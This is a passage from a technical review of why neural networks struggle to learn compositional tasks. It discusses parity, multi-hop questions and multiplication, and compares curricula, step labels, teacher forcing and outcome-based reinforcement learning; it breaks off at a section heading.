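Raising the accuracy of each step from 90 to 99 per cent raises the score on 50 steps from almost nothing to 61 per cent. If researchers record only whether the final result is completely right, steady progress on each step can look like a new ability appearing suddenly. Schaeffer, Miranda and Koyejo (2023) made this argument in *Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?* They showed that some apparently sudden gains in arithmetic became gradual when they gave partial credit for nearly correct answers. The explanation works best for long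 answers such as the digits of a product, where one wrong digit makes the whole answer wrong.

The failures on two-hop questions must come mostly from combining facts, not from recalling them. The models of Karmim and colleagues were 97 per cent accurate on single facts, so they would have been $0.97^2$, or 94 per cent, accurate on two hops if errors simply multiplied. Their measured accuracy was about 1 per cent.

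An alternative is to assume instead that each *join* between two facts has its own chance of success. For Gemini 3 Pro with filler, a success rate of 60 per cent per join predicts 36 per cent on three hops, close to the measured 34. But it also predicts 22 per cent on four hops, where the model was near chance. In *ImplicitHop*, the best two-hop result of 64 per cent would predict about 26 per cent on four hops, more than twice what any of the three models achieved. Longer chains therefore seem to be harder for some reason besides the additional chances of error. Running out of layers is a plausible cause, though the longer questions may also involve harder facts.

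Errors that multiply across steps could explain a little of the extra data that Yao and colleagues found models need for questions with more hops. To get 80 per cent of four-hop questions right, a model has to get each step right about 95 per cent of the time, compared with 89 per cent for two-hop questions. But the choice of threshold hardly matters, because four-hop accuracy jumps from 6.3 to 100 per cent when the data doubles from 50 to 100 times the base amount. The implied accuracy per step, which is the fourth root of the four-hop accuracy, is 38 per cent with the base amount of data, 50 per cent with 50 times as much, and 100 per cent with 100 times as much. Most of the improvement in accuracy per step therefore also comes in that doubling.

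The scoring method also cannot explain plateaus in the loss itself, such as those in the two-step image task. The usual loss for such tasks falls with every small increase in the probability of the right answer, so steady progress toward that answer would lower the loss steadily.

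## Adding simpler tasks to the training data

A network that cannot learn a task from examples of that task alone may learn it quickly when the training data also contain simpler tasks that use its parts. Michaud, Parker-Sartori and Tegmark (2025), in *On the creation of narrow AI*, measured this effect with a family of parity tasks they call compositional multitask sparse parity. Each input has 64 ordinary bits and four control bits. Each control bit is assigned a hidden set of four ordinary bits, and the sets do not overlap. In an atomic task, a single control bit is on, and the label is the parity of its four hidden bits. In the composite task, all four control bits are on, and the label is the parity of all 16 hidden bits.

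None of the 40 networks trained on the composite task alone learned it within two billion examples. When the data contained the four atomic tasks and the composite task in equal shares, 27 of 40 networks with two hidden layers learned the composite task within the same number of examples. Those that succeeded typically did so within 200 million examples, only a fifth of which, or 40 million, were composite. The networks trained on the composite task alone failed despite seeing 50 times as many composite examples.

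There are about $4.9\times10^{14}$ ways to choose 16 bits out of 64, but only 635,376 ways to choose four. The atomic tasks make each four-bit parity useful on its own, since computing it lowers the loss on a fifth of the data. Once the network computes all four parities, it only has to learn that the composite label is their product, which is itself a small parity with few candidates, a kind that networks learn easily. Unlike in a staircase function, where the simpler terms are part of the same label, here they come from separate examples, and the composite labels don't change.

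A second hidden layer helped, probably because the first layer can compute the four parities and the second can combine them. With one hidden layer, 19 of 40 networks learned the composite task from the mixed data, compared with 27 with two. That difference could be chance, but the networks with two hidden layers also learned much faster, and a further test suggested that this was not because they had more weights. Even with one hidden layer, the mixed data worked better than composite examples alone. These networks had no later layer in which to combine the parities, so the atomic tasks must also help in some other way, perhaps by revealing which 16 of the 64 bits matter.

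Michaud and colleagues describe the task as "fairly contrived" and say it is unclear whether real tasks show effects this strong. In many fields, a narrow system can learn from narrow data. A self-driving car, for instance, does not need to train on a broad collection of text. Even with the simpler tasks added, 13 of the 40 networks with two hidden layers failed.

### Shorter chains and polynomial cost

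Wang and colleagues prove a similar benefit for $k$-fold composition, where long chains alone give a statistical query learner almost no signal. They add shorter chains of 1, 2, 4 and so on up to $k$ hops, which can start at any step of the full chain. The answer to a one-hop question is just $\sigma_i(\pi_i(x))$, where $\sigma_i$ is visible and $\pi_i$ is hidden.

The agreement between a guessed chain and the true one depends on the product $c_1c_2\cdots c_k$, where $c_j$ measures the quality of the guess for step $j$. For a one-hop question, it depends on only one factor. A better guess for $\pi_i$ therefore immediately produces more correct answers, even if the learner has learned nothing about the other hidden permutations. One-hop questions are enough for the first attention layer to learn all $k$ permutations. The later layers only have to learn to join two chains of equal length.

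The first version of the training procedure uses one chain length per stage, from shortest to longest. Each stage takes one large gradient step on the weights that control attention, then one on the output weights. Wang and colleagues prove that about $k^4N^6$ examples are enough for $N$ items, ignoring constants and logarithms. For ten items, the table compares this with the learner from the earlier calculation, which trains only on full-length chains and guesses the hidden permutations. For that learner, the table counts only the examples needed to detect the signal from a typical random guess.

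| Hops | Full-length chains only | Guarantee with shorter chains |
|---|---|---|
| 4 | 5 million | 260 million |
| 8 | $2\times10^{14}$ | 4 billion |
| 16 | $4\times10^{29}$ | 66 billion |

At four hops the guarantee is the larger number, so it is probably far from tight, but the growth rates matter more than the individual values. Doubling the chain length multiplies the guarantee by 16, whereas going from eight to 16 hops multiplies the other column by about $10^{15}$.

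In the second version, the training data include all the chain lengths at once, and the same number of examples is enough. Each layer starts by attending evenly to everything, so its output contains no information about the chain. In the idealised training process, a layer receives no gradient until the layer before it has learned its task. The first gradient step therefore trains the first layer, the second step trains the second layer, and so on. As a result, the network learns the short chains first, even though the examples are not presented in order of length.

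Both proofs assume a network with much of its structure already in place. The number of hops must be a power of two. Each chain length has its own output weights, which read from the layer that should handle that length. The value matrices, which control what each layer passes on, are fixed in a form that determines which layer handles which length but contains no information about the hidden permutations. Wang and colleagues show that these matrices would receive no gradient on average if they started at zero, so a network that had to learn them would need another source of signal.

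### Mixing in simpler questions or starting with them

Mixing in simpler tasks worked less well in Yao and colleagues' experiments on invented people. When they included two- and three-hop questions from the start, the network still needed 100 times the base amount of data to learn four-hop questions, or two million four-hop questions. Training on the shorter questions first cut this to five times the base amount. For three-hop questions, training on two-hop questions first cut the requirement from ten times the base amount to twice.

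In the ordered version, the network trained first on two-hop questions, then on two- and three-hop questions together, and finally on all three lengths. The mixed and ordered versions used the same shorter questions and the same total number of training steps, so the difference must come from the order. Yao and colleagues also chose test questions that contained none of the shorter training questions, which prevented the networks from reusing a memorised answer.

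They attribute the benefit to the network building a circuit gradually. In the first stage, the early layers learn to look up the first person in the chain, and in later stages the network adds further look-ups. A network that sees only four-hop questions has to build all of these at once. Compared with two-hop questions, the ordered approach still needed twice as much data for three hops and five times as much for four.

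These results do not strictly contradict the theorem about mixtures, because a polynomial can be large. For chains of four hops and groups of 100 items, $k^4N^6$ is about $2.6\times10^{14}$, far more than the two million questions that the mixed training required. But the theorem does not explain why ordering would matter, and in the experiment ordering reduced the number of questions required by a factor of 20.

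One likely reason is that the four-hop questions did harm while the network was still learning the shorter ones. In the idealised mathematics, the later layers receive no gradient until they can use it, but an ordinary network starts from random weights, so all its layers receive some gradient from the first step. If the same questions recur during training, the network can lower the loss on them by memorising the answers, and this may use up layers that it would need for look-ups. Starting with shorter questions delays this memorisation until the network has learned the look-ups.

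Michaud and colleagues' networks had little opportunity to memorise examples, because the ordinary bits had $2^{64}$ possible settings and the same example almost never appeared twice.

The tasks also differ in how many combinations they contain. In $k$-fold composition, each step has a single hidden permutation, while each hop in the questions about people can use any of 20 relations. Yao and colleagues found that having more combinations increases the amount of data needed. The special structure that the proofs assume does not seem essential, since Wang and colleagues' standard transformer learned the four-hop task from 100,000 mixed examples without any ordering. No experiment has yet separated the effect of memorisation from that of the number of combinations.

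### Curricula built from pieces of the task

A learner can also create simpler tasks by cutting a long one into pieces. *Learning to Reason with Curriculum II* (Rajaraman, Huang and colleagues, 2026) analyses this for computations that apply one unknown rule $\pi$ repeatedly. At each step $t$, the computation reads an input $w_t$ and updates its state to $s_t=\pi(s_{t-1},w_t)$. For example, the state could be the last digit of a running total. The learner has to predict the state after $T$ steps.

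Because the rule never changes, a model that can handle a short piece can handle a long sequence one piece at a time. But errors accumulate. If the model gets each of $L$ pieces wrong with probability $\epsilon$, it gets the whole sequence wrong with probability up to $L\epsilon$. To guarantee 75 per cent accuracy over a million single steps, the error on each step must be at most one in four million, and reaching that accuracy directly takes a number of examples proportional to $T$.

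Boosting reduces the number of labels needed for high accuracy. It trains several models in turn, each with more weight on the examples that earlier ones got wrong, and combines their predictions by vote. For pieces of length $\tau$, the learner then needs about $d\,(\tau+T/\tau)$ labels, ignoring constants and logarithms, where $d$ measures how varied the candidate rules are. This number is smallest when $\tau=\sqrt T$, which for a million steps gives about $2{,}000d$ labels instead of $1{,}000{,}000d$.

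The algorithm, AutoLearn, cuts the pieces into smaller pieces in the same way until only single steps remain. The number of labels it needs grows with the sequence length $T$ as $2^{\tilde O(\sqrt{\log T})}$, which is slower than any fixed positive power of $T$. By contrast, Rajaraman and colleagues prove that a learner needs a number of labels proportional to $T$ if it labels every state of its training sequences.

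The size of the advantage at realistic lengths is uncertain because the formula has an unknown constant in the exponent. For $T=2^{20}$, about a million steps, $\sqrt{\log_2 T}$ is about 4.5. If the constant is 1, the formula gives a factor of 22. If it is 3, the factor is about 11,000, and if it is 5, the factor is larger than $T$.

The guarantee also depends on strong assumptions:

- The learner can ask for the correct state at any step of any sequence, and each answer costs the same as one label.
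- The rule is deterministic, and the current state contains everything that matters about the past.
- The set of candidate rules includes the true one, and a subroutine can always find a candidate that fits all the single-step examples.

The method uses the subroutine instead of gradient descent, so the theorem gives the number of labels needed but doesn't show whether a network would find the rule. Still, the method splits a long computation into single steps, each with its own label, which removes the dependence between parts that makes gradient descent fail.

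A second version of the algorithm replaces the correct states with a checker, which only confirms or rejects a guess. This version needs a starting model that can already solve blocks of $B$ steps with reasonable probability. Suppose the model solves half of all blocks and a sequence has 20 of them. It gets the whole sequence right about once in a million attempts, so training on complete sequences would almost never produce a success. The resources AutoLearn needs depend on the success rate for a single block, and otherwise grow roughly in proportion to the length of the sequence. This explains how a model can extend a skill to longer problems, but the model must first learn to solve short blocks some other way.

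### The order in which language models learn skills

The text used to train large language models is not sorted from easy to hard, but it contains both simple and complicated tasks, so it might work like the mixtures above. *What Do Language Models Learn and When?* (Liu, Sun and colleagues, 2026) proposes the Implicit Curriculum Hypothesis, which states that models acquire skills in a stable order during pretraining, with components before the tasks composed of them.

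Liu and colleagues tested ten models with 410 million to 13 billion parameters, using about 20 saved versions of each from the first trillion tokens of training. The test set had 53 simple tasks, such as copying a word, turning "run" into "running" or naming a country's capital, and 38 composite tasks that chain such operations, like turning "run" into "RUNNING". They recorded when each model first passed a fixed accuracy on each task. For all 45 pairs of models, they then compared the order in which the two models learned the tasks.

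With the threshold at 80 per cent, the average rank correlation was 0.81, where 1 means an identical order. The correlations ranged from 0.64 to 0.93, even though the models came from several families and had trained on different data. Copying came first, followed by simple changes to words, then translation and other tasks that need knowledge, and finally a long tail of harder tasks.

In 54 of the 76 cases that Liu and colleagues counted, the composite task appeared no earlier than either of its components. These cases include ties, which are likely with only about 20 saved versions to compare. The composite task appeared before one component in 19 cases and before both in three. All three involved finding the first letter of a word, so something about that test may be responsible.

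The result also depends on how one defines when a model has learned a task. When Liu and colleagues used a fraction of each model's own best score instead of a fixed accuracy, the agreement between models fell substantially. They suggest that a weak model can reach a fraction of its own low maximum without being able to do the task. That objection is reasonable, but with a fixed threshold, tasks that a model never learned count as tied for last place, which raises the correlation when two models fail on the same tasks.

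For each task, Liu and colleagues also averaged a model's internal vectors over prompts that the model answered correctly. Tasks with similar averages had similar learning curves, and this similarity was enough to predict much of the learning curve of a held-out composite task. When they predicted from simple tasks only, the average error rose for every model, by 0.135 on an accuracy scale from 0 to 1. Composite tasks therefore seem to have something in common in how they are learned that simple tasks lack, possibly the step of combining simple tasks.

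A consistent order does not show that learning the components helped the models learn the composite tasks. The scoring alone would produce much of the pattern, because errors compound across steps. A model needs about 89 per cent accuracy on each of two operations to reach 80 per cent on the combination, so the composite task would come later even if practising the components had no effect on how the model learned to combine them. Simple operations are probably also more common in text, which would lead all the models to learn them early. Liu and colleagues stress that the dependencies come from how they designed the tasks, and that they are not making a claim about how the models compute the answers.

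Ordinary text also lacks the simpler tasks that models need to learn some compositional functions. For example, Allen-Zhu's models could barely combine two facts from a prompt after training on a trillion tokens.

### How often a part is needed

Minniti, Kulanthaivelu and Sproat (2026), in *Neural Dynamics as the Composition of Quantized Units*, derive an approximate rule for when a network acquires a part. Let $p_q$ be the share of training examples that need part $q$, which they call its *demand*. Let $s_q$ measure how strongly the gradient from those examples pushes the weights toward a working version of the part, and let $d_q$ be the distance the weights still have to move. If the other examples contribute nothing on average, a gradient step of size $\eta$ covers a distance of about $\eta\,p_q s_q$. The time needed is therefore

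$$T_q\approx\frac{d_q}{\eta\,p_q s_q}=\frac{\kappa_q}{\eta\,p_q},\qquad \kappa_q=\frac{d_q}{s_q}.$$

The quantity $\kappa_q$ is the part's *conditional complexity*, which depends on which other parts the network already has. For example, $x^8$ may be hard to learn directly but much easier for a network that can already square a number, because squaring three times gives the answer. A part that is not useful on its own has an $s_q$ close to zero, so its conditional complexity is very large. More examples that need the part help very little until the network learns the other parts that make it useful.

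The rule implies that changing how often each task appears in the data can change the order in which a network learns the same tasks. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a parent task has a complexity of 10, and a child task that could build on it has a complexity of 30 when learned directly. If the child is 1.1 times as common as the parent, the learning times for parent and child are in the ratio of 10 to 27, so the network learns the parent first. If the child is five times as common, the ratio is 10 to 6, and the network learns the child first.

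Minniti and colleagues observed such a reversal in a small Boolean task. The parent tasks were parities of a few hidden bits. Each child task applied *nand*, the operation from which the digital organisms built EQU, to a parent's result and another parity. When child questions were 1.1 times as common as parent questions, the networks learned the parents first. When child questions were five times as common, the networks learned most of the children first, and the loss curves suggested that they did so without using the parents. The researchers ran the experiment from only three random starts.

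The choice of *nand* probably matters here, because a partial solution lowers the loss. The output has 0.81 bits of uncertainty when nothing is known about the inputs. A network that computes one of the two parities can lower this to 0.5 bits, because the output must be 1 whenever that parity is 0. In a related experiment, the loss on one such task paused at about half a bit before falling further. A network can therefore make progress on a child task without first learning the parent task. With the 16-bit parity of Michaud and colleagues, a partial solution does not lower the loss, so making the composite task more common would be unlikely to help. Their networks trained only on composite examples never learned it.

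The formula is hard to use for prediction because $d_q$ and $s_q$ both refer to a working part that the network has not yet built. It works best for tasks of equal complexity, where only demand varies. Minniti and colleagues trained a network on 64 separate two-bit parities with different frequencies, and the network generally learned more common parities earlier, with a rank correlation of $-0.80$ between frequency and learning time. A smooth overall loss curve can hide many sudden improvements. In this experiment, the loss on each task dropped suddenly, but the drop in the combined loss was about 23 times as wide as that of a typical single task.

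Sometimes a network starts to improve at one skill just as it finishes learning another. Ziming Liu and colleagues (2025) named this the domino effect. According to Michaud and colleagues, Liu's work shows that hierarchical relationships between tasks can cause it. Minniti and colleagues note that an imbalance between tasks can also cause it. For instance, if an optimiser takes steps of fixed length, a common task accounts for most of each step until the network has learned it. A rarer task then accounts for almost the whole step, so the network starts to improve at it rapidly, even if the two tasks have nothing in common. The domino effect therefore does not prove that the second skill was built on the first.

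Changing the training data is a better test of dependence. Mayee Chen and colleagues (2023), whose work Liu and colleagues describe, count one skill as depending on another only if training on the second reduces the data needed to learn the first. Michaud and colleagues ran this kind of test for parity when they removed the atomic tasks. Such a test would be much harder in pretraining, because almost every page of ordinary text involves copying words and forming plurals.

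## Supervising the intermediate steps

Simpler tasks give each part its own training examples. Labels on the intermediate steps do the same within a single example of the hard task. To compute the parity of six hidden inputs, for instance, one can multiply the first two, multiply the result by the third, and continue until all six are included:

$$z_1=x_{i_1}x_{i_2},\qquad z_2=z_1x_{i_3},\qquad\dots,\qquad z_5=z_4x_{i_6}=y .$$

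This turns a parity of $k$ inputs into $k-1$ steps, each a parity of two values. Suppose the training data contain the correct value of every $z_j$, and the learner can use earlier values as inputs to later steps. With 50 inputs and $k=6$, there are 1,225 possible pairs for $z_1$, 1,275 for $z_2$, and 6,635 for all five steps together. A learner trained with only $y$ as the label has to choose among 15,890,700 sets of six inputs.

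Neither value in a pair is useful alone, but the product of the right pair matches the step's label in every example, while the product of a wrong pair is uncorrelated with it. With 1,000 examples, the sampling error in these correlations is about 0.03, so the right pair is easy to identify.

### Early comparisons

Gülçehre and Bengio (2016), in *Knowledge Matters*, gave an early demonstration using images that each contained three pentominoes (shapes made of five squares) in random positions, rotations and sizes. The label indicated only whether all three were the same shape. Every general-purpose learning method they tested did no better than chance. They then split a network into two parts and trained the first to recognise which shape was at each location. In an earlier version, Gülçehre and Bengio (2013) reported that a network trained this way learned the task perfectly from a few tens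 of thousands of examples. They suspected the difficulty came from composing two highly nonlinear tasks, and they compared the extra labels to the concepts that people learn from one another.

The step labels turned out to be unnecessary. Ramapuram and Webb (2018), in *A New Benchmark and Progress Toward Improved Weakly Supervised Learning*, solved the same task from the final labels alone, using newer training methods and a generic network with 98.5 per cent fewer parameters. Even their copy of the original network began to improve after more than 1,000 epochs, so the training signal had been weak but not absent. *Learning richness modulates equality reasoning in neural networks* (2025) found that networks could learn a two-shape version without a curriculum, provided training changed their internal features enough.

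In 2017, Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues compared end-to-end and decomposed training on problems with varying numbers of parts. Each example consisted of $k$ small images, each showing a slanted line. Each line belonged to one of two classes, depending on the direction of its slant, and the final label was the parity of the $k$ classes. One network scored the images and a second network combined the scores. End-to-end training used only the final label, while decomposed training also used the class of each line.

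Decomposed training succeeded within 2,500 steps, while end-to-end training made no progress with three or more images, even after 20,000 steps. The final label gives information about one line only in combination with the classes of all the others, which an untrained network does not know. Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues measured the signal-to-noise ratio of the gradient that reached the image network. The ratio stayed constant for decomposed training, but for end-to-end training it fell below the precision of 32-bit numbers at three images.

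Step labels can also reduce noise when the final result already gives the right gradient on average. In another of their experiments, a network had to divide an investment among $k$ shares after reading a news item that affected only one of them. The profit on the whole investment and a label naming the affected share give the same expected gradient. But the other shares move at random, so the gradient from the profit has about $k$ times the variance at the start of training.

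### Parity with the steps written out

Wies and colleagues train a network to output each intermediate parity before its final answer. During training, the network receives the correct earlier results at each step, a practice called *teacher forcing*. At test time it uses its own results, so errors can accumulate, but the probability of a wrong final answer is at most the sum of the steps' error rates when their inputs are correct.

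Wies and colleagues prove that a simple recurrent network trained by SGD with labels for the intermediate steps can learn parity in a number of updates that grows only polynomially with the number of inputs. Without those labels, full gradient descent needs exponentially many updates. The positive result covers every function that a computer can evaluate in polynomial time, including those thought to be unlearnable from final answers alone, because each gate's output in the function's circuit can serve as a labelled step.

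They found a similar gap in transformers as large as BERT-base, a standard language model of the time. A transformer trained only on the parity of 16 out of 32 inputs had learned nothing after more than two million training steps, but it learned the task easily when given labels for the intermediate steps.

#### One update with the true steps

Kim and Suzuki (2025), in *Transformers Provably Solve Parity Efficiently with Chain of Thought*, prove that a single gradient update is enough to learn parity when the network receives the correct earlier steps. Like Wies and colleagues, they arrange the $k-1$ two-bit steps as a tree of pairs instead of a running product.

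The one-layer transformer has the two-bit operation built in. A fixed function $\phi$ with $\phi(0)=-1$ and $\phi(\pm1)=1$ turns the average of two bits into their product, because the average is $\pm1$ when the bits agree and 0 when they differ. The network only has to learn which two positions each step should attend to.

Attention starts out even across all earlier positions. The gradient for step $m$ contains averages of the form $\mathbb{E}[x_m x_\alpha x_\beta]$, where $x_m$ is the step's label and $x_\alpha$ and $x_\beta$ are two earlier values. If these are the step's two inputs, the product is always 1. For other pairs the average is close to zero. With somewhat more than $d^2$ examples for $d$ inputs, the gradient is of order $d^{-2}$ on the two correct positions and smaller everywhere else. One very large gradient step then moves nearly all the attention to the correct positions.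 The model learns all the steps at once, because learning one step doesn't require the others to produce usable inputs first.

Training is harder if the network must use its own intermediate results, because an untrained step returns $-1$ almost every time, which is useless to the next step. Kim and Suzuki therefore also run the network on random, unlabeled inputs. If a result in one level of the tree is nearly constant on those inputs, a filter blocks the level above. With this filter, and with weights rounded to whole numbers after each update, the network provably learns one level per update. This takes $\log_2k$ updates in total, or five for 32 hidden inputs. The loss still contains a label for every step.

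Kim and Suzuki also ran more ordinary training, with small steps and without the rounding, on parities of 32 inputs out of 64:

| Training method | Result |
|---|---|
| Label on the final answer only | No progress |
| Labels on all steps, network uses its own results | Loss on the steps falls, but the final answer stays at chance |
| Labels on all steps, with the filter | Learns one level after another |
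| Labels on all steps, with teacher forcing | Learns the task |

The second row shows that labels alone may not be enough. The last step gets no useful input until every step below it is correct, and errors in the lower steps disrupt the training of the higher ones.

### Multiplying four-digit numbers

Multiplication is a more familiar task with the same difficulty. Bai, Pres and colleagues (2025), in *Why Can't Transformers Learn Multiplication?*, trained small transformers to multiply two four-digit numbers and output the product immediately, last digit first. If $a_i$ and $b_j$ are the digits of the two numbers, counted from the right starting at zero, each output digit $c_k$ comes from a running sum $\hat c_k$:

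$$\hat c_k=\sum_{i+j=k}a_ib_j+\Big\lfloor\frac{\hat c_{k-1}}{10}\Big\rfloor,\qquad c_k=\hat c_k \bmod 10 .$$

The second term in $\hat c_k$ is the carry from the previous position. For $8331\times5015=41{,}779{,}965$, the calculation goes as follows.

| Position $k$ | Sum of digit products | Running sum, with carry | Output digit |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 5 | 5 | 5 |
| 1 | 16 | 16 | 6 |
| 2 | 18 | 19 | 9 |
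| 3 | 48 | 49 | 9 |
| 4 | 23 | 27 | 7 |
| 5 | 15 | 17 | 7 |
| 6 | 40 | 41 | 1 |
| 7 | none | 4 | 4 |

With ordinary training, a two-layer transformer got fewer than 1 per cent of products completely right, although it got about 81 per cent of individual digits right. It learned the digits at positions 0, 1 and 7 almost immediately and the digit at position 2 later, but it never learned those at positions 3 to 6. Accuracy was just as low on the training examples, so the network had not memorised them. A 12-layer model got stuck in the same way.

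Bai and colleagues trace the failure to missing long-range dependencies, meaning the network never learned to combine all the distant input digits that a middle digit depends on. A short calculation shows why training does little to teach this. The sum at position 3 contains four products. If the digits are random and we ignore the carry, we can calculate how often a learner that knows only some of these products would correctly guess the last digit of the sum.

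| Products known | Best possible accuracy |
|---|---|
| None | 10.7% |
| One | 11.6% |
| Two | 14.5% |
| Three | 27% |
| All four | 100% |

The first product adds less than one percentage point, while the fourth adds 73. Keeping only the last digit hides partial progress almost as well as parity does.

#### Removing the written steps gradually

Bai and colleagues trained the same two-layer architecture to 100 per cent accuracy using implicit chain of thought, a method developed by Deng and colleagues. At first, the training examples included the written calculation between the question and the answer, with the partial products and their running sums. After each pass through the data, the researchers deleted eight more tokens from the beginning of the calculation. Training converged after 13 passes, and by the end the model received only the two numbers and had to give the answer directly.

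The product model suggests why the removal has to be gradual. Each deletion forces the network to compute a small piece of the calculation internally. The network can already use that piece in everything that follows, so the missing piece affects the loss immediately.

In the trained network, the first layer's heads each attended to pairs of digits, one from each number, and stored information about their products at earlier positions. The second layer then collected the products it needed for each output digit. Bai and colleagues could read the running sum from this network's internal vectors with a linear formula, but much less accurately from the failed network's vectors.

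#### A label for the running sum

Bai and colleagues then trained a network without any written steps, but with an auxiliary loss, an extra term that trained two second-layer attention heads to predict the running sum at each output position through a linear formula. The total loss was $L=L_{\text{answer}}+\lambda L_{\text{sum}}$, where $L_{\text{sum}}$ is the average squared error of these predictions and $\lambda$ sets its weight. The two-layer model reached 99 per cent accuracy.

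The running sum is a much better training target than its last digit because each product contributes to it separately. At position 3, again ignoring the carry, each of the four products accounts for a quarter of the sum's variance. The network can even start with individual digits, because a larger digit gives a larger product on average. For random digits, a weighted sum of the digits alone explains 83 per cent of the variance. With the auxiliary loss, the network can therefore learn the effects of single digits first and then their products.

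Models can learn multiplication of a fixed length without step labels. Bai and colleagues cite an experiment in which a two-billion-parameter language model reached 95 per cent accuracy through ordinary fine-tuning. *On the Mirage of Long-Range Dependency, with an Application to Integer Multiplication* (Wei, 2026) cites another that raised accuracy on five-digit numbers from 0 to 99.9 per cent by combining several techniques, including a deeper network and a curriculum from short to long numbers.

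#### Whether multiplication needs distant digits

Wei argues that the long-range dependency comes from writing the numbers in one line, not from multiplication itself. He arranges two binary numbers as a grid, with $a_ib_j$ in row $i$ and column $j$. Each value then moves diagonally, one cell at a time, until it reaches the first column, where carries pass from each row to the next. Every operation involves only neighbouring cells.

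A network with 321 parameters, which repeatedly applies one small convolutional rule, learned this procedure from numbers of two to six bits. It then multiplied every tested pair correctly, including numbers of 4,096 bits. Transformers given the same grid learned to predict a single step perfectly, but failed when they had to repeat it on larger grids.

These results show that the distance between digits depends on the layout, but not that a better layout would have been enough. The grid already contains all the partial products when the calculation begins. Wei also trained the network on random intermediate states with the correct next state as the label, so every step was fully supervised. A fair test of the layout alone would use only the final products as labels.

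### Labels on the wrong steps

Labelling every output does not help if the hard step is not one of the outputs. *The pitfalls of next-token prediction* (Bachmann and Nagarajan, 2024) shows this with the path-star task, which uses a graph made of several arms that meet at a central node. A language model receives the central node, the node at the end of one arm, and a shuffled list of the graph's edges, and has to write out the path from the centre to that end.

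The model's only real decision is which arm to enter. To decide, it must trace the correct arm back from its end, and no label covers this search. With teacher forcing, every later node is easy to predict because the input already contains the correct previous node, so the model only has to look up the next edge. The model quickly learns this shortcut, which Bachmann and Nagarajan call the Clever Hans cheat, after a horse that seemed to do arithmetic but was reading its questioner's body language. From then on, the later nodes contribute almost nothing to the gradient, and the model can learn the search only from the label on the first node.

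If the model could not see the correct earlier nodes, it would have to search for each later node itself, and those labels would become useful again. Bachmann and Nagarajan tested this by replacing the correct nodes in the input with uninformative placeholders, and some models then learned the task. *The Mystery of the Pathological Path-star Task for Language Models* (2024) notes that the method worked inconsistently, but accepts the result as further evidence that teacher forcing causes the problem.

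A transformer can represent the solution but fails to learn it. *Language Models, Graph Searching, and Supervision Adulteration* (2025) examined whether ordinary language models could learn the task with teacher forcing, which was still an open question. It attributes the same effect to too much supervision of the wrong kind, since the easy labels absorb the training signal needed to learn the search.

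Teacher forcing thus helps with parity but hurts with path-star. In parity, each step depends on the true earlier steps, and each label requires a new piece of the algorithm. But in path-star, the model can use the true earlier steps to predict all but one of the labels without searching.

### Computation without written steps

Models also have trouble learning to use filler tokens, which are meaningless symbols that give them extra positions to compute with. In *Let's Think Dot by Dot*, Pfau and colleagues (2024) showed that transformers could use a row of dots to solve two artificial tasks that they could not solve by answering immediately. The models learned this only when the training data also provided dense supervision, in the form of worked solutions whose steps could be computed in parallel.

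One would expect this from the loss, because predicting another dot is trivial and the label on a dot gives no information about what the model should compute at that position. The recent large models answered more two-hop questions correctly after a count from 1 to 300 despite having no known training of this kind, so broad training may teach some use of filler.

Models can also carry out their intermediate steps in internal vectors. They are usually trained to do this in stages that gradually replace written steps, as in implicit chain of thought. Hao and colleagues (2024) developed one such method, Coconut, and found that without the stages it did no better than training the model to answer immediately. But the running-sum experiment used a single stage and no written steps, so stages are not essential if the hidden computation has its own labels.

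The evidence is mixed on whether models can learn without stages or step labels. In Kim and Suzuki's experiment, the answer-only version learned nothing, even though it passed its results through the same layer repeatedly and so had room for every step. Kohli and colleagues' recurrent networks learned to chain facts internally without labels on the intermediate people or items, but their training data stated each fact separately, and the longest chains also required a curriculum. It is unclear whether this works for tasks whose parts are not useful on their own.

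### What the labels cost

Someone has to know the right steps to label them. Labels are easy to produce for multiplication because a short program can compute every running sum. For parity, anyone who can label the intermediate products already knows which inputs are hidden, so they don't need to train a network to find them. Bai and colleagues acknowledge that their auxiliary loss applies only to multiplication. Rewarding correct steps instead of labelling them requires the same kind of knowledge.

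For other tasks, people may know only some of the steps. A few labels can help a lot when the remaining steps are small. With six hidden inputs out of 50, a single label on the product of the first three reduces the search from 15,890,700 sets to 19,600 for the first half and 16,215 for the second. With 20 hidden inputs out of 100, a label at the halfway point still leaves about $1.7\times10^{13}$ candidate sets for the first ten inputs alone. Wies and colleagues' proof for parity uses a number of labels that grows with the length of the input, and they leave open whether a fixed number could give a similar advantage.

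## Reinforcement learning from final outcomes only

Checking a final answer usually takes less knowledge than labelling the steps that lead to it. For example, a computer can run a program against test cases even if nobody has written a correct solution. In outcome-based reinforcement learning, the model writes its own steps and receives a reward of 1 if the final answer is right and 0 if it is wrong.

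Policy-gradient methods sample attempts from the model and make the successful ones more likely. If $p_\theta(\tau)$ is the probability that the model writes the attempt $\tau$, and $r(\tau)$ is its reward, the gradient of the average reward $J$ is

$$\nabla_\theta J=\mathbb{E}\big[r(\tau)\,\nabla_\theta\log p_\theta(\tau)\big].$$

A failed attempt contributes zero to this average, so a batch with no successes leaves the weights unchanged. Giving 0 for success and $-1$ for failure would not help, because subtracting the same number from every reward doesn't change the expected gradient. GRPO, a common method for language models, samples a group of attempts at each question and compares each reward with the group's average. If all the attempts fail, every reward equals the average, so the rewards contribute nothing to the gradient.

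Suppose a solution takes ten independent steps and earns the reward only if all ten are right. If each step is right half the time, one attempt in 1,024 succeeds on average, and the chance of at least one success in 64 attempts is about 6 per cent.

| Accuracy per step | Attempts that succeed | Groups of 64 with a success | Gradient on each step |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.1% | 6% | 0.0005 |
| 0.6 | 0.6% | 32% | 0.002 |
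| 0.7 | 3% | 84% | 0.008 |
| 0.8 | 11% | 99.9% | 0.021 |
| 0.9 | 35% | Almost 100% | 0.035 |

The last column assumes that each step has one adjustable number $z_i$, the log-odds of getting that step right. The whole chain succeeds with probability $P=p_1p_2\cdots p_k$, and

$$\frac{\partial P}{\partial z_i}=P\,(1-p_i),\qquad \frac{dP}{dt}=P^2\sum_i(1-p_i)^2 .$$

As in the product model, the gradient on each step depends on how good all the other steps are. While $P$ is small, the sum changes much more slowly than $P$ does, so the time before $P$ starts rising quickly is roughly inversely proportional to its starting value. Other things being equal, a model that starts with one success in a thousand attempts takes ten times as long to reach that point as one that starts with one in a hundred.

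### Combination locks

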